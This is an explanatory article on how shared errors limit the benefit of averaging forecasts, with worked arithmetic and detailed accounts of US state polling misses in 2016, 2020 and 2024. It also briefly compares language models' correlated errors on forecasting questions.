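# Correlated errors in forecasts: election polling misses and forecasts of AI progress

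## Why averaging forecasts fails when they share an error

Forecast aggregation combines many predictions of the same event or quantity into one, usually by taking their mean or median. Newspapers do this with election polls, central banks with economists' growth estimates, and forecasting websites with their users' probabilities. It works because people make different mistakes. Some guess too high and others too low, so the average ends up closer to the truth than most of the individual guesses. If everyone errs in the same direction, the average is wrong in that direction too, however many people take part. In 2016, for example, US polls in several decisive states all understated Donald Trump's support. Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are also often published as the median answer in an expert survey or the consensus of a forecasting tournament, so they could have the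 same weakness.

The classic demonstration of averaging is a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the British statistician Francis Galton described in *Nature* in March 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in the west of England paid sixpence to guess the ox's dressed weight. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) re-examines the data. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than one per cent above the actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

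James Surowiecki made the story famous in his 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds*. He also explains that averaging depends on independence, which "keeps the mistakes that people make from becoming correlated" (quoted in Lachauer's 2004 review, *The Wisdom of Crowds*). In the usual statistical account, set out in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, averaging works when individual errors are uncorrelated (or, better still, negatively correlated) and people are right on average. Independence has been part of the theory since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror votes independently and is more likely right than wrong. Real forecasters' errors are never exactly uncorrelated or exactly right on average, so it helps to know how much small departures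 from these conditions reduce the benefit of averaging.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

Suppose n people forecast the same quantity. Each person's error is the sum of a shared error, which is the same for everyone, and an individual error. Both parts vary from question to question and can be positive or negative. Each forecaster's total error has variance s² (its average squared size). The error correlation ρ, a number from −1 to 1, measures how strongly two forecasters' errors move together. In this simple set-up, ρ is also the fraction of s² that comes from the shared error.

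Averaging leaves the shared part alone, since everybody has the same one, and it adds ρs² to the variance of the average whatever n is. The personal parts have variance (1 − ρ)s² each, and n unrelated errors of that size average down to (1 − ρ)s²/n. Together:

variance of the average = s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the bracket equals 1/n and averaging enough forecasts can bring the result as close to the truth as desired, but if ρ is positive, the bracket cannot fall below ρ however many forecasts are averaged.

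The effective number translates this into heads. It is the number m of fully independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the average at hand. Since m independent forecasters have an average with variance s²/m, we can set s²/m equal to the expression above and solve:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the result climbs towards 1/ρ and never passes it.

If the errors of 100 forecasters correlate at 0.3, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 3.3 independent forecasts would, because 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.26. Adding another 900 forecasters raises that figure only to 3.33. Averaging 100 independent forecasts would cut the typical error to a tenth of one person's, but at this correlation it cuts the error only to 55 per cent. Averaging a million forecasts would still leave it at 55 per cent.

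| Error correlation ρ | 10 forecasters count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this formula for a decision-maker who consults several experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described the resulting ceilings as "remarkably low". *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the same quantity to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 under the name "design effect". The version above assumes that all forecasters are equally good and that every pair is equally correlated. Real groups are less uniform, so the effective number is only approximate.

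Shared error is also hard to detect from the forecasts themselves, because they scatter around their average only through the personal parts of their errors. The variance of this visible spread is about (1 − ρ)s², so a group whose error is mostly shared seems to agree closely. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) describes twelve evaluators with similar training, whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, though it cuts random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's.

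In a single election or on a single question, the shared error is one number, which statisticians would call a bias. Across many questions, it becomes a correlation if forecasters are too high together on some and too low together on others. A bias that always points the same way is easier to correct, because anyone with a record of past results can subtract it. If the direction changes from one occasion to the next, we can use the record to estimate the likely size of the next shared error but not its direction.

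### Four reasons why errors move together

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when nobody forecast badly. If a hundred people each give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, they will all be wrong by the same amount on every toss. Their errors will correlate perfectly over many tosses, although each person gave the best possible forecast. An unpredictable event can have the same effect on forecasts of elections or AI progress. It might be a scandal in the last days of a campaign or a research breakthrough that nobody had grounds to expect. Anyone who blames forecasters for a shared miss therefore has to show that a better forecast was possible at the time.

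In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites from earlier work on human forecasters, which did not use the same questions. At a correlation of 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. But Spiro measures each error as the stated probability minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome shifts all three errors in the same direction. Part of the correlation therefore comes from unpredictable outcomes, but part comes from a flaw the models share, because all three put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

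Forecasters also err together because they have the same information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. Each of them got the same five facts, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60. Studies of other fields found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. Some of these figures measure correlation between forecasts rather than between errors, and they can't be used directly in the formula because good forecasts resemble each other by being close to the truth. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the strongest influence on agreement between judges is how closely the pieces of evidence correlate with one another. Two doctors who order different tests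 will still reach the same diagnosis, and make the same mistake, if both tests respond to the same thing.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) splits the error of an AI forecasting agent into a public part, from documents that every agent reads, and a private part, from documents that only one agent reads. When all agents get identical input, their errors correlate at 1 and averaging cancels nothing. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) covers groups that vote or take a median. It treats shared evidence and discussion as common causes of the members' judgments, and assumes those judgments are independent only once the common causes are taken into account. The median then gets more accurate as the group grows, but it never becomes infallible unless members tend to judge well in every possible situation. Enlarging the group doesn't help when the shared evidence is misleading.

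Shared information is often not a fault. Spiro also looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, to see whether the human crowd had drifted towards the models' answers. It had, slightly (a correlation of 0.20), but the crowd was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, no clear influence of the models remained. This is weak evidence about AI influence, because the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. But it does show why joint movement alone does not prove that one group influenced the other, since people who read the same accurate news should move together. The harm comes when forecasters copy each other and lose what each of them knew separately. Findings on this conflict, with some experiments on social influence reporting herding and others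 reporting better estimates.

Forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth less often than one would hope, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), because forecasters mostly use overlapping data and similar techniques. For example, nearly all pollsters weight their responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population, such as the share of college graduates. Most also need a likely-voter model, a rule for deciding which respondents will vote. If pollsters use similar rules, unexpected turnout among young people makes all their polls wrong in the same direction.

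*All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) recalculates the results of surveys that the polling analyst's own publication commissioned from May to July, without any new interviews. The published figures had Democrats 7.1 points ahead in the contest for the US House. A newer benchmark for how many Americans identify with each party raised the lead to 7.9 points. Counting independents who lean towards a party as members of that party raised it to 8.7, and a finer breakdown raised it to 9.2. Morris regards every version as defensible. If pollsters make such choices differently, their errors partly cancel, but if they all use the same benchmark, they share any error in it.

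The wording of a question can give every answer the same error, which is easy to overlook. Most election polls ask how people would vote "if the election were held today", according to *Polling Accuracy*, a guide by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body. If voters change their minds later, every poll is off by the same amount. Forecasting questions have a resolution rule, the written condition that decides how the question is settled. Suppose a question asks whether an AI system will pass some test by December, and the organisers count the date the result is published. Forecasters who were thinking of the date of the test itself will all make the same error. Better forecasters would not fix this, because the error comes from how the question was written.

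### What a poll's margin of error leaves out

Polling is a useful comparison for AI forecasting because many organisations estimate the same number within a few weeks, officials count the votes, and specialists publicly investigate the misses. Most forecasting records lack these features. AAPOR convenes a task force to investigate after each election cycle, and pollsters change their methods in response. They did so as early as 1948, after firms stopped interviewing too early and their polls wrongly showed Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman. Strictly speaking, a poll estimates present opinion and does not forecast, but the distinction matters little in the last month before a vote, because *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) found errors about as large one week before the election as one month before.

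The margin of error that a pollster reports normally covers only sampling error, the random error that comes from asking a sample instead of everyone. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives it as plus or minus 3 points on one candidate's share for a random sample of 1,067 people. Headlines usually give the lead instead, which has about twice the error because a sample with too many Republicans tends to have too few Democrats. At that sample size, a reported Republican lead of 5 points is compatible with anything from a 1-point deficit to an 11-point lead. Other errors double in the same way. In a two-candidate race, a poll that puts one candidate 2 points too high gets the lead wrong by 4, so two accounts of the same polling miss can differ by a factor of two because one measures the share and the other measures the lead.

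Sampling error is often the smaller part of a poll's total error. A poll may also be unable to reach some voters, those who answer may differ politically from those who do not (nonresponse bias), and people may misread a question or misreport what they think. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level contests between 1998 and 2014 with the actual results. The typical error on a candidate's share was 3.5 points, about twice what the reported margins implied. The 95 per cent intervals contained the result for 73 per cent of Senate polls and 88 per cent of presidential polls. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* reports a similar pattern in 10,443 polls, using data up to 2025. Of these, 23 per cent missed by more than the theoretical margin, compared with an expected 5 per cent.

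Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the study of 4,221 polls, agreed in a comment under the blog post *Survey Statistics* that doubling every reported margin should not become a rule. The reported margin shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias may not, so a huge sample of volunteers can have a large error despite a tiny reported margin.

How much averaging helps depends mainly on how much of the error the polls share. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimated the average shared error at 2.1 points of vote share in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in state-level presidential contests. Across all the elections, the errors centred on zero, so they did not consistently favour either party. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, these figures imply that they make up about half of a Senate poll's squared error, which puts the ceiling 1/ρ at about two. On this rough estimate, any number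 of polls of one Senate race is worth at most about two polls with independent errors. Within a state, the shared errors in races for different offices also correlated at 0.39 to 0.50. A shared error that stays constant through a campaign does not distort the trend, because it cancels out when one compares this week's average with last week's.

### Scoring a probability

A poll estimates a share of the vote, but many forecasts give a probability, which requires a different measure of accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. One who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is the baseline to beat. On Spiro's 568 questions, the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 and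 the best of the three language models scored 0.161. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because some questions are harder to predict than others. On fair coin flips, for example, nobody can do better than 0.25 in the long run.

Under the Brier score, averaging forecasts improves on the forecasters' average score only when their forecasts differ. Suppose two forecasters give 90 and 50 per cent for an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the mean of their forecasts, 70 per cent, scores 0.09. The gain of 0.04 equals the squared distance of each forecast from the mean. Had both said 70 per cent, each forecast and the mean would have scored 0.09, and the second forecaster would have added nothing.

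## 2016: state polls that missed in the same direction

Americans elect their president state by state. Each state has a number of electors, 538 in all, and nearly every state gives all of its electors to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs a majority, 270, to win. In 2016 the Democrat, Hillary Clinton, won the national popular vote by 2.1 percentage points, but the Republican, Donald Trump, won states worth 306 electoral votes and became president.

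National polls put Clinton about 3 points ahead on average, and their typical error on the margin was 2.2 points, half the average for national polls since 1936. State polls did much worse. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) reports the findings of AAPOR's committee on 423 state polls from the end of the campaign. Their average error on the margin was 5.1 points, the largest in the five presidential elections from 2000 to 2016. The committee also averaged the errors with their signs, so that a miss towards Clinton cancels an equal miss towards Trump. That average was 3.0 points in Clinton's favour, whereas unrelated errors would have averaged close to zero.

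In Wisconsin, polls from the last two weeks of the campaign had Clinton ahead by 2 to 12 points, but Trump won by 0.7. All of those polls overestimated Clinton's margin, by 6.5 points on average. Polls also overestimated her margin by an average of between 4 and 5 points in Pennsylvania and 3.5 in Michigan. Trump won the three states by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. Winning all three would have given Clinton 278 electoral votes and the presidency.

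The size and direction of the error varied by state. FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting site that Nate Silver founded, compared its polling averages with the results a few days after the vote. Clinton fell short by about 6 points in Iowa, Ohio and Wisconsin, 5 in Pennsylvania and 4 in Michigan and Minnesota, but beat the averages in eleven states and the District of Columbia, most of them safely Democratic. Silver thought that these opposite errors had offset each other in the national polls. Kennedy and colleagues looked for that pattern in the raw data of four national polls and found it in none, though only one of the four was designed to allow estimates for single states. Their own explanation is that state polls are cheaper. Live telephone interviewers conducted 36 per cent of national polls but 18 per cent of polls in the closest states. A live telephone poll costs around $100,000, against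 $5,000 to $15,000 for one that uses automated calls or an online panel.

### Why similar polls produced 71 per cent and 99 per cent

The day before the vote, the *New York Times* listed several forecasters' estimates of Clinton's chance of winning. *Statistical Models and Uncertainty*, a set of EC242 course notes, reproduces the list: 71 per cent at FiveThirtyEight, 85 at the newspaper itself, 89 at PredictWise, 92 at Daily Kos, 98 at the Huffington Post and more than 99 at Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium. Two of the forecasters gave slightly lower figures themselves. Drew Linzer, who built the Daily Kos model, put Trump's chances at around 12 per cent, or 88 for Clinton, in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), and Wang wrote of 98 to 99 per cent two days before the vote.

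The forecasters largely agreed about the polls. Wang wrote afterwards on the Princeton Election Consortium site that they all had very similar margins between Clinton and Trump. They disagreed about how wrong the polls might be, and above all about whether polls that were wrong in one state would be wrong in the same way in others. FiveThirtyEight named this last disagreement as the most important reason it gave Clinton a lower chance of winning. Many people still counted its forecast as wrong.

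A small example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a candidate leads by 3 points in each of three states. The error in each state's polling average is the sum of a shared error, identical in all three states, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 3 points, and a state-specific error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Both follow a bell curve. The total error in each state then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6 points, and the errors of any two states have a correlation of 9/13, or about 0.69. The candidate has a 20 per cent chance of losing any given state.

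A modeller who treats the three errors as independent cubes that chance and gets about 0.8 per cent for losing all three states. The true figure is about 8 per cent. If the shared error is zero, each state is fairly safe and the chance of losing all three is about 3 in 10,000. If the shared error is 3 points against the candidate, each state has an even chance of being lost, and the chance of losing all three is 12.5 per cent. At 6 points against, it is 81 per cent. Averaging over all possible shared errors, weighted by their likelihood, gives the 8 per cent. A candidate who has lost one of the states loses the other two about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent if the errors were independent.

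Shared error can help a favourite who needs to win every state. In the same example, it lowers the chance of losing at least one of the three states from 49 to 35 per cent. Clinton, however, seemed to have states to spare. Linzer's final forecast gave her 323 electoral votes, 53 more than she needed, so Trump had to overturn several leads at once. That would be very unlikely if the polling errors were independent, but a single shared error can cause it.

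Wang's model first treated the errors in different states as independent and calculated how far all the state polls would have to move together to make the election a toss-up. On 6 November that figure was 2.6 points, so the model took Trump's chance of winning to be the chance that a shared error would exceed 2.6 points in his favour. Wang (2016), in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, put the likely size of that error at under one point. The table repeats the calculation with other sizes, using Wang's 2.6-point lead and error curve (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more likely than a bell curve does).

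| Assumed size of the shared error, in points on the margin | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 68% |

Wang's post gives Clinton a 95 per cent chance of winning with an uncertainty of 1.1 points. After the election, he estimated that FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty had corresponded to about four points, which in his own formula gives almost exactly FiveThirtyEight's 71 per cent. The difference in assumed uncertainty can therefore account for nearly the whole gap between the two forecasts. Wang later wrote in *The New Gilded Age, By The Numbers* that an allowance of two points would have put Clinton at 68 per cent. The lead and formula from 2016 give about 86 per cent for two points, so some other part of the calculation must have changed too.

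Wang relied on the previous six presidential elections, in which the shared error in his measure had averaged only 0.6 points and had tended to favour the leader. Silver used polling averages since 1972. National averages in the final week had missed by about 2 points, and state averages by more. Six elections are a very small sample, and state polls had a worse record than Wang's figure implies. They had leaned towards the Republican by 1.9 points in 2000 and by 2.3 in 2012, according to Kennedy and colleagues, who compare the direction of the miss in any given year to a coin flip. An allowance of 2 points was therefore reasonable given the evidence available before the vote.

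Wang also argued that tracking the lead from day to day would reveal any error the states shared. Tracking can reveal only an error that changes over time, because a constant error does not affect the trend.

Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) made a related calculation for an imaginary state resembling Michigan, where Clinton led by about 3.5 points. A 99 per cent chance of a Clinton win drops to 84 per cent if the polls are 2 points too favourable to her, and to 37 per cent if they are 4 points too favourable. This shows how fragile a 99 per cent forecast is, but it assumes that the forecaster knows which way the polls are wrong, which nobody did. A forecaster who knows only the likely size of the shared error has to widen the range of possible results in both directions, which lowers the favourite's chance towards 50 per cent but never below it.

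FiveThirtyEight also widened the range by simulating errors common to a region or demographic group, in addition to a national error, and by allowing for more uncertainty when many voters had not settled on a main candidate. About 12 per cent of voters in the final national polls supported neither Clinton nor Trump, compared with 3 per cent who supported neither main candidate in 2012. Days before the vote, the site published an article titled *Trump Is Just A Normal Polling Error Behind Clinton* (2016).

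### Measuring the shared part

The study of 4,221 state-level polls, which found errors about twice as large as the reported margins imply, also offers a check on these allowances. A chart of all the errors cannot show whether polls of the same race miss together or merely scatter, so Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model that separates the two. For each poll of a given race:

poll result = a random draw from a bell curve with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n + τ²

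logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

Here v is the Republican's actual share of the vote, n is the number of respondents and t is the time left until election day. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps p between 0 and 100 per cent. The terms α and β describe the error shared by every poll of a race. α is the size of that error on election day, and β lets it grow or shrink as the day approaches. In the variance, p(1 − p)/n is the ordinary sampling error, and τ² is any extra scatter, for example from weighting or from differences between polling firms. Some races had few polls, so the model pulls their estimates towards the average of the others. On simulated polls with no shared error, the model estimated a shared error of only 0.2 points, which suggests that it does not produce much shared error where none exists.

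In the real polls, the shared error in state-level presidential races averaged 1.2 points. The scatter for all three offices was 2.2 to 2.8 points, compared with the 2 or so that random sampling would produce. The shared error showed no consistent trend over the years, although response rates fell from 36 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2012.

These figures are for a candidate's share of the two-party vote. On the margin, the presidential figure becomes an average miss of 2.4 points, and if the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3. That is a little below the 3.6 in the three-state example and several times Wang's allowance. The study measured the error that polls of one race share and how it carries over to other races in the same state, but an Electoral College forecast also depends on how errors carry over from state to state, so this isn't a direct test of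 Wang's number.

Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2017), in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations*, applied the same model to 1,905 state polls from the presidential elections of 2004 to 2016. They estimated an average shared error of 2.6 points of vote share in 2016, compared with 0.9 to 1.4 in the previous three elections. The scatter of individual polls had hardly changed, so almost all the extra error in 2016 was shared error, which more polls cannot remove.

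Bon and colleagues then extended the model to estimate how much of the shared error came from undecided voters. Pollsters usually either drop these voters from the count, which is equivalent to dividing them in proportion to the candidates' existing support, or split them evenly. If undecided voters heavily favour one candidate, either method adds the same error to every poll. In 2016, an estimated 5.5 per cent of voters were still undecided on election day, compared with 3.0 to 3.8 per cent in earlier years, and they attribute 2.1 points of shared error to these voters. The remaining election-day error is 1.1 points, about the same as in earlier elections.

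The share of the error attributed to undecided voters is less certain than the total error. The model estimates one undecided-voter effect per year for each group of states (close, strongly Republican or strongly Democratic). That estimate could include any other error shared by the whole group, such as too many graduates in the samples. The model also counts people as undecided if they had already chosen Trump but told the pollster they were undecided.

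### Late deciders and too many graduates

AAPOR's committee also studied the same voters using the exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted. In Wisconsin, 14 per cent of voters said they had decided in the final week, and they chose Trump over Clinton by 59 to 30 per cent. Those who had decided earlier favoured Clinton by 2 points. The table shows how much late deciders added to Trump's margin in each state, as reported by Kennedy and colleagues, alongside the size of the polling miss. The last column covers the committee's other main finding, on education.

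| | Average miss towards Clinton (points on the margin) | Trump's gain from late deciders (points on the margin) | Share of final polls weighted by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 6.5 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Pennsylvania | 4 to 5 | 2.3 | 33% |
| Michigan | 3.5 | 1.4 | 18% |
| National | 1.3 | 0.8 | 52% |

If the exit poll is right, late decisions could explain about two thirds of the miss in Wisconsin, half in Pennsylvania and less than half in Michigan. These are probably upper limits, because some of the polls included interviews from the final week, which would have caught part of the movement. If late deciders had split evenly, Clinton might have won Wisconsin and Florida, but probably not Michigan or Pennsylvania.

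To the extent that voters changed their minds, the polls were right when taken, and the error came from treating them as a forecast. The committee could not establish why late deciders moved to Trump. One statistical analysis found that Clinton lost about 2 points immediately after the director of the FBI announced a review of new evidence about her emails on 28 October. But her lead had started shrinking several days earlier and recovered slightly before the vote, so the committee called the evidence for an effect mixed.

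Pew Research Center interviewed the same 1,254 people before and after the election. Eleven per cent reported a different vote from the one they had announced, which is normal. In earlier elections such people had split almost evenly or favoured one side by at most 7 points, but in 2016 they favoured Trump by 16. Some of them may have been hiding their support before the election, a theory known as the "shy Trump" effect.

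Most of the committee's tests went against the theory of shy Trump voters. Shy voters should be more willing to admit their choice to a computer than to an interviewer, but in the closest states online polls understated Trump's margin by 3.2 points and live telephone polls by only 1.6. Shy voters should also have hidden support for Trump more than support for other Republicans, but in the live telephone polls that asked about both races, Trump beat the polls by 1.4 points and Republican Senate candidates beat them by 1.3. Andrew Gelman's blog (2016) gave another reason for doubt, which was that Trump beat the polls by the most in states such as North Dakota and West Virginia, where his supporters had little reason to be embarrassed. The Senate result suggests that the polls had too few Republican voters in general, which would explain the errors in both races.

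One likely reason is education. People with more schooling answer surveys more often, so nearly every raw sample contains too many graduates. Pollsters can correct this by weighting, but most state pollsters did not. (The committee assumed that pollsters who did not disclose their method had not weighted by education, so the true shares could be slightly higher than those in the table.)

Failing to weight by education had done little harm before 2016. In 2012 the least and the most educated voters both strongly favoured Barack Obama, so the extra people with postgraduate degrees in poll samples roughly made up for the missing voters with little schooling. In 2016 support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so the same imbalance overstated her support. The University of New Hampshire's pollster had never weighted by education and had a good record. Its final poll put Clinton 11 points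 ahead in a state she won by 0.4. Weighting the same interviews by education produced a tie. The same correction cut Clinton's lead in a Michigan State University poll from 17 points to 10, still far from Trump's narrow win there. That poll had done most of its interviews before mid-October, so it also missed the late movement towards Trump.

A pollster's past accuracy therefore did not reveal this fault, which caused errors only after the link between education and voting changed. The change then affected every pollster who had left out the same correction.

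The committee could not measure how much of the total miss came from not weighting by education, because the firms that used automated calls, which accounted for about 40 per cent of state polls, did not share their raw data, and many of them apparently never asked about education. Across the three states in the table, more weighting did not go with smaller misses, though three states are too few to show a pattern. Among five online pollsters who covered the same seven contests, the three who weighted by education did no better than the two who did not. Weighting could also make a poll worse. CNN's Florida poll matched the result almost exactly before any adjustment, but ended up several points too favourable to Clinton after the pollster raised the share of Black voters from 10 to 14 per cent, expecting a turnout that did not happen. Adding education to the weighting was still the obvious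 fix for 2020 for telephone polls that had left it out.

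## 2020 to 2026: repaired polls and new shared errors

By 2020, most state pollsters weighted their samples by education, the main fix that followed from the 2016 errors. Of the 317 state presidential polls that disclosed their weighting in the last two weeks of the campaign, 92 per cent did so. The polls still did worse than in 2016. The political scientist Josh Clinton chaired AAPOR's next task force, which collected 2,858 polls from the whole campaign and judged accuracy by those from the last two weeks. According to Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, national polls overstated the lead of the Democrat, Joe Biden, over Donald Trump by 3.9 points on average, and state polls overstated it by 4.3. Biden won, but the error in national polls was the largest in 40 years. Polls of races for senator and governor were 6.0 points too favourable to Democrats.

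As in 2016, the task force averaged the errors both with their signs (the signed error) and without them (the absolute error). If all the polls err in the same direction, the two averages are equal in size.

| Average error on the margin, in points | Signed (towards the Democrat) | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| National polls, 2016 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| National polls, 2020 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| State polls, 2016 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
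| State polls, 2020 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

A typical state poll missed the result by as much in 2020 as in 2016. But the polls shared more of their error in 2020, so few of the misses cancelled out, whereas many had in 2016.

### Which causes the 2020 data ruled out

Late deciders explained part of the miss in 2016 but appear to explain little of it in 2020. Only 4 per cent of respondents in the final state polls in 2020 named neither Biden nor Trump, so even if all of them had voted for Trump, the margin would have moved by less than the 4.3-point miss. In the exit poll, about 5 per cent of voters nationally said they had decided in the last week. They favoured Trump but were so few that they moved the national margin by only 0.8 points. In six of the seven states the task force examined, late deciders favoured Biden. The error also barely shrank as the election approached, though it should have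 if voters were still changing their minds.

The task force again found no sign of "shy" Trump voters. The error was larger in Senate and governor races than in the presidential race, and it appeared in every interviewing method.

The task force matched respondents in 13 polls with official voting records to check whether Biden supporters had told pollsters they would vote and then stayed at home. In Arizona, 94 per cent of Biden's supporters and 93 per cent of Trump's had voted, and the gap was as small in most other states. This test covers only a few pollsters, so it doesn't rule out errors in the likely-voter models that other firms used.

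To test whether the samples had the wrong mix of people, the task force reweighted the raw answers from 19 telephone polls so that each poll matched the actual result, then looked at which groups' shares had changed. In a Pennsylvania poll, the shares of each age group, race, sex and level of education hardly changed, but the share of Democrats fell from 40 per cent in the published version to 38 per cent, and the share of Republicans rose from 37 to 39 per cent.

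### Why nonresponse was the main suspect but not a proven cause

These tests left nonresponse bias as the most likely explanation. Trump had told his supporters that polls were fake, so some may have refused to answer them as a political act. The polls also missed by more in states where Trump was popular. They were 5.3 points too favourable to Biden in states that Trump had won by more than five points in 2016, and 3.5 points too favourable to him in states that Hillary Clinton had won by more than five points.

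Clinton and colleagues explain why the Pennsylvania result does not show that the polls simply had too few Republicans. Suppose the samples had the right number of Republicans, Democrats and independents, but the independents who liked Trump refused to take part and those who liked Biden were eager to. Pollsters cannot give more weight to people who never answered, so the only way to make such a poll match the election result is to give more weight to the Trump supporters who did answer, most of whom are Republicans. The test would then point to a shortage of Republicans even though independents had caused the whole error.

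The same problem appeared with past votes. Trump won Wisconsin by 1 point in 2016. In the Wisconsin poll that the task force re-examined, respondents' recalled 2016 votes put him 3 points ahead after weighting, so the sample had enough people who had voted for him. But to match the 2020 result, the sample would have needed to show Trump winning by 12 points in 2016. The Trump voters who answered polls may have been less loyal to him than those who did not, or his 2016 voters may have turned out in 2020 at a higher rate than Clinton's. The poll data fit either explanation.

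New voters could also have produced the error. In the Michigan poll, 14 per cent of respondents said they had not voted in 2016, but the true share, based on voter records, was between 27 and 34 per cent. The new voters in the poll who named a candidate favoured Biden by 56 points, while a rough estimate from the change in vote totals was 18 points. If polls overstated Biden's lead among new voters by 20 points, and new voters were 30 per cent of the electorate, that alone would make the overall margin wrong by 6 points, more than the whole miss. Settling the cause would have required the opinions of people who did not answer the polls.

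In *A conversation about U.S. election polling problems in 2020*, Keeter (2021) asked Josh Clinton whether pollsters were stuck in a game of whack-a-mole. Clinton called the year "pretty much a perfect storm", citing the pandemic, record turnout, eager Democrats and a candidate who discouraged his supporters from answering polls, but said the task force could not prove the errors were unique to 2020. Its report had left open whether they would continue, return only in presidential elections, or disappear along with Trump or the pandemic.

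### 2024: smaller errors in the same direction

Polls of the 2022 midterm elections had almost no shared error. In 2024, when Trump was a candidate again, the shared error returned at a little over half its 2020 size. In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues analysed 611 results from polls in the last two weeks before the election. Across all offices, the average absolute error was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020. State presidential polls were more accurate than in any presidential year since 1944.

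The polls still overstated Democratic margins, by 2.7 points across all offices. National presidential polls had an average absolute error of 2.6 points and a signed error of 2.5, so nearly all of them overstated Kamala Harris's margin. The table gives the same report's signed error for each election since 2016. The report's method differs slightly from that of the 2020 task force, so some figures do not match those above.

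| Election | Average signed error, all offices (points on the margin) | Party that the polls overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 | Democrats |
| 2018 (midterm) | 0.1 | Democrats |
| 2020 | 4.6 | Democrats |
| 2022 (midterm) | 0.6 | Republicans |
| 2024 | 2.7 | Democrats |

Polls have erred in the same direction in three straight presidential elections, which is rare. Since the 1930s, they have understated each party about equally often. Pasek and colleagues link part of the 2024 error to turnout. Most polls assumed an electorate much like 2020's, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. Polls also overstated Harris's support among Hispanic voters and underestimated how many people who had skipped 2020 would vote.

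Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024. They had no advantage in 2022, when the average poll did not lean towards Democrats. The task force suggests that these firms may tend to publish numbers that favour Republicans, which would make them more accurate whenever other polls lean towards Democrats.

### How past-vote weighting works, and when it misleads

Many pollsters had meanwhile adopted a second repair, weighting their samples by politics as well as demographics. In 2020, about a fifth of the state polls that disclosed their methods weighted by party or past vote. By 2024, nearly 70 per cent of national polls did so, according to Pew Research Center's *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026). The 70 per cent includes polls that weighted only by party, so it is an upper limit for past-vote weighting.

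Past-vote weighting relies on most people voting for the same party each time. A pollster asks respondents how they voted in the last presidential election, compares the answers with the official result, and gives more weight to whichever side has too few people in the sample.

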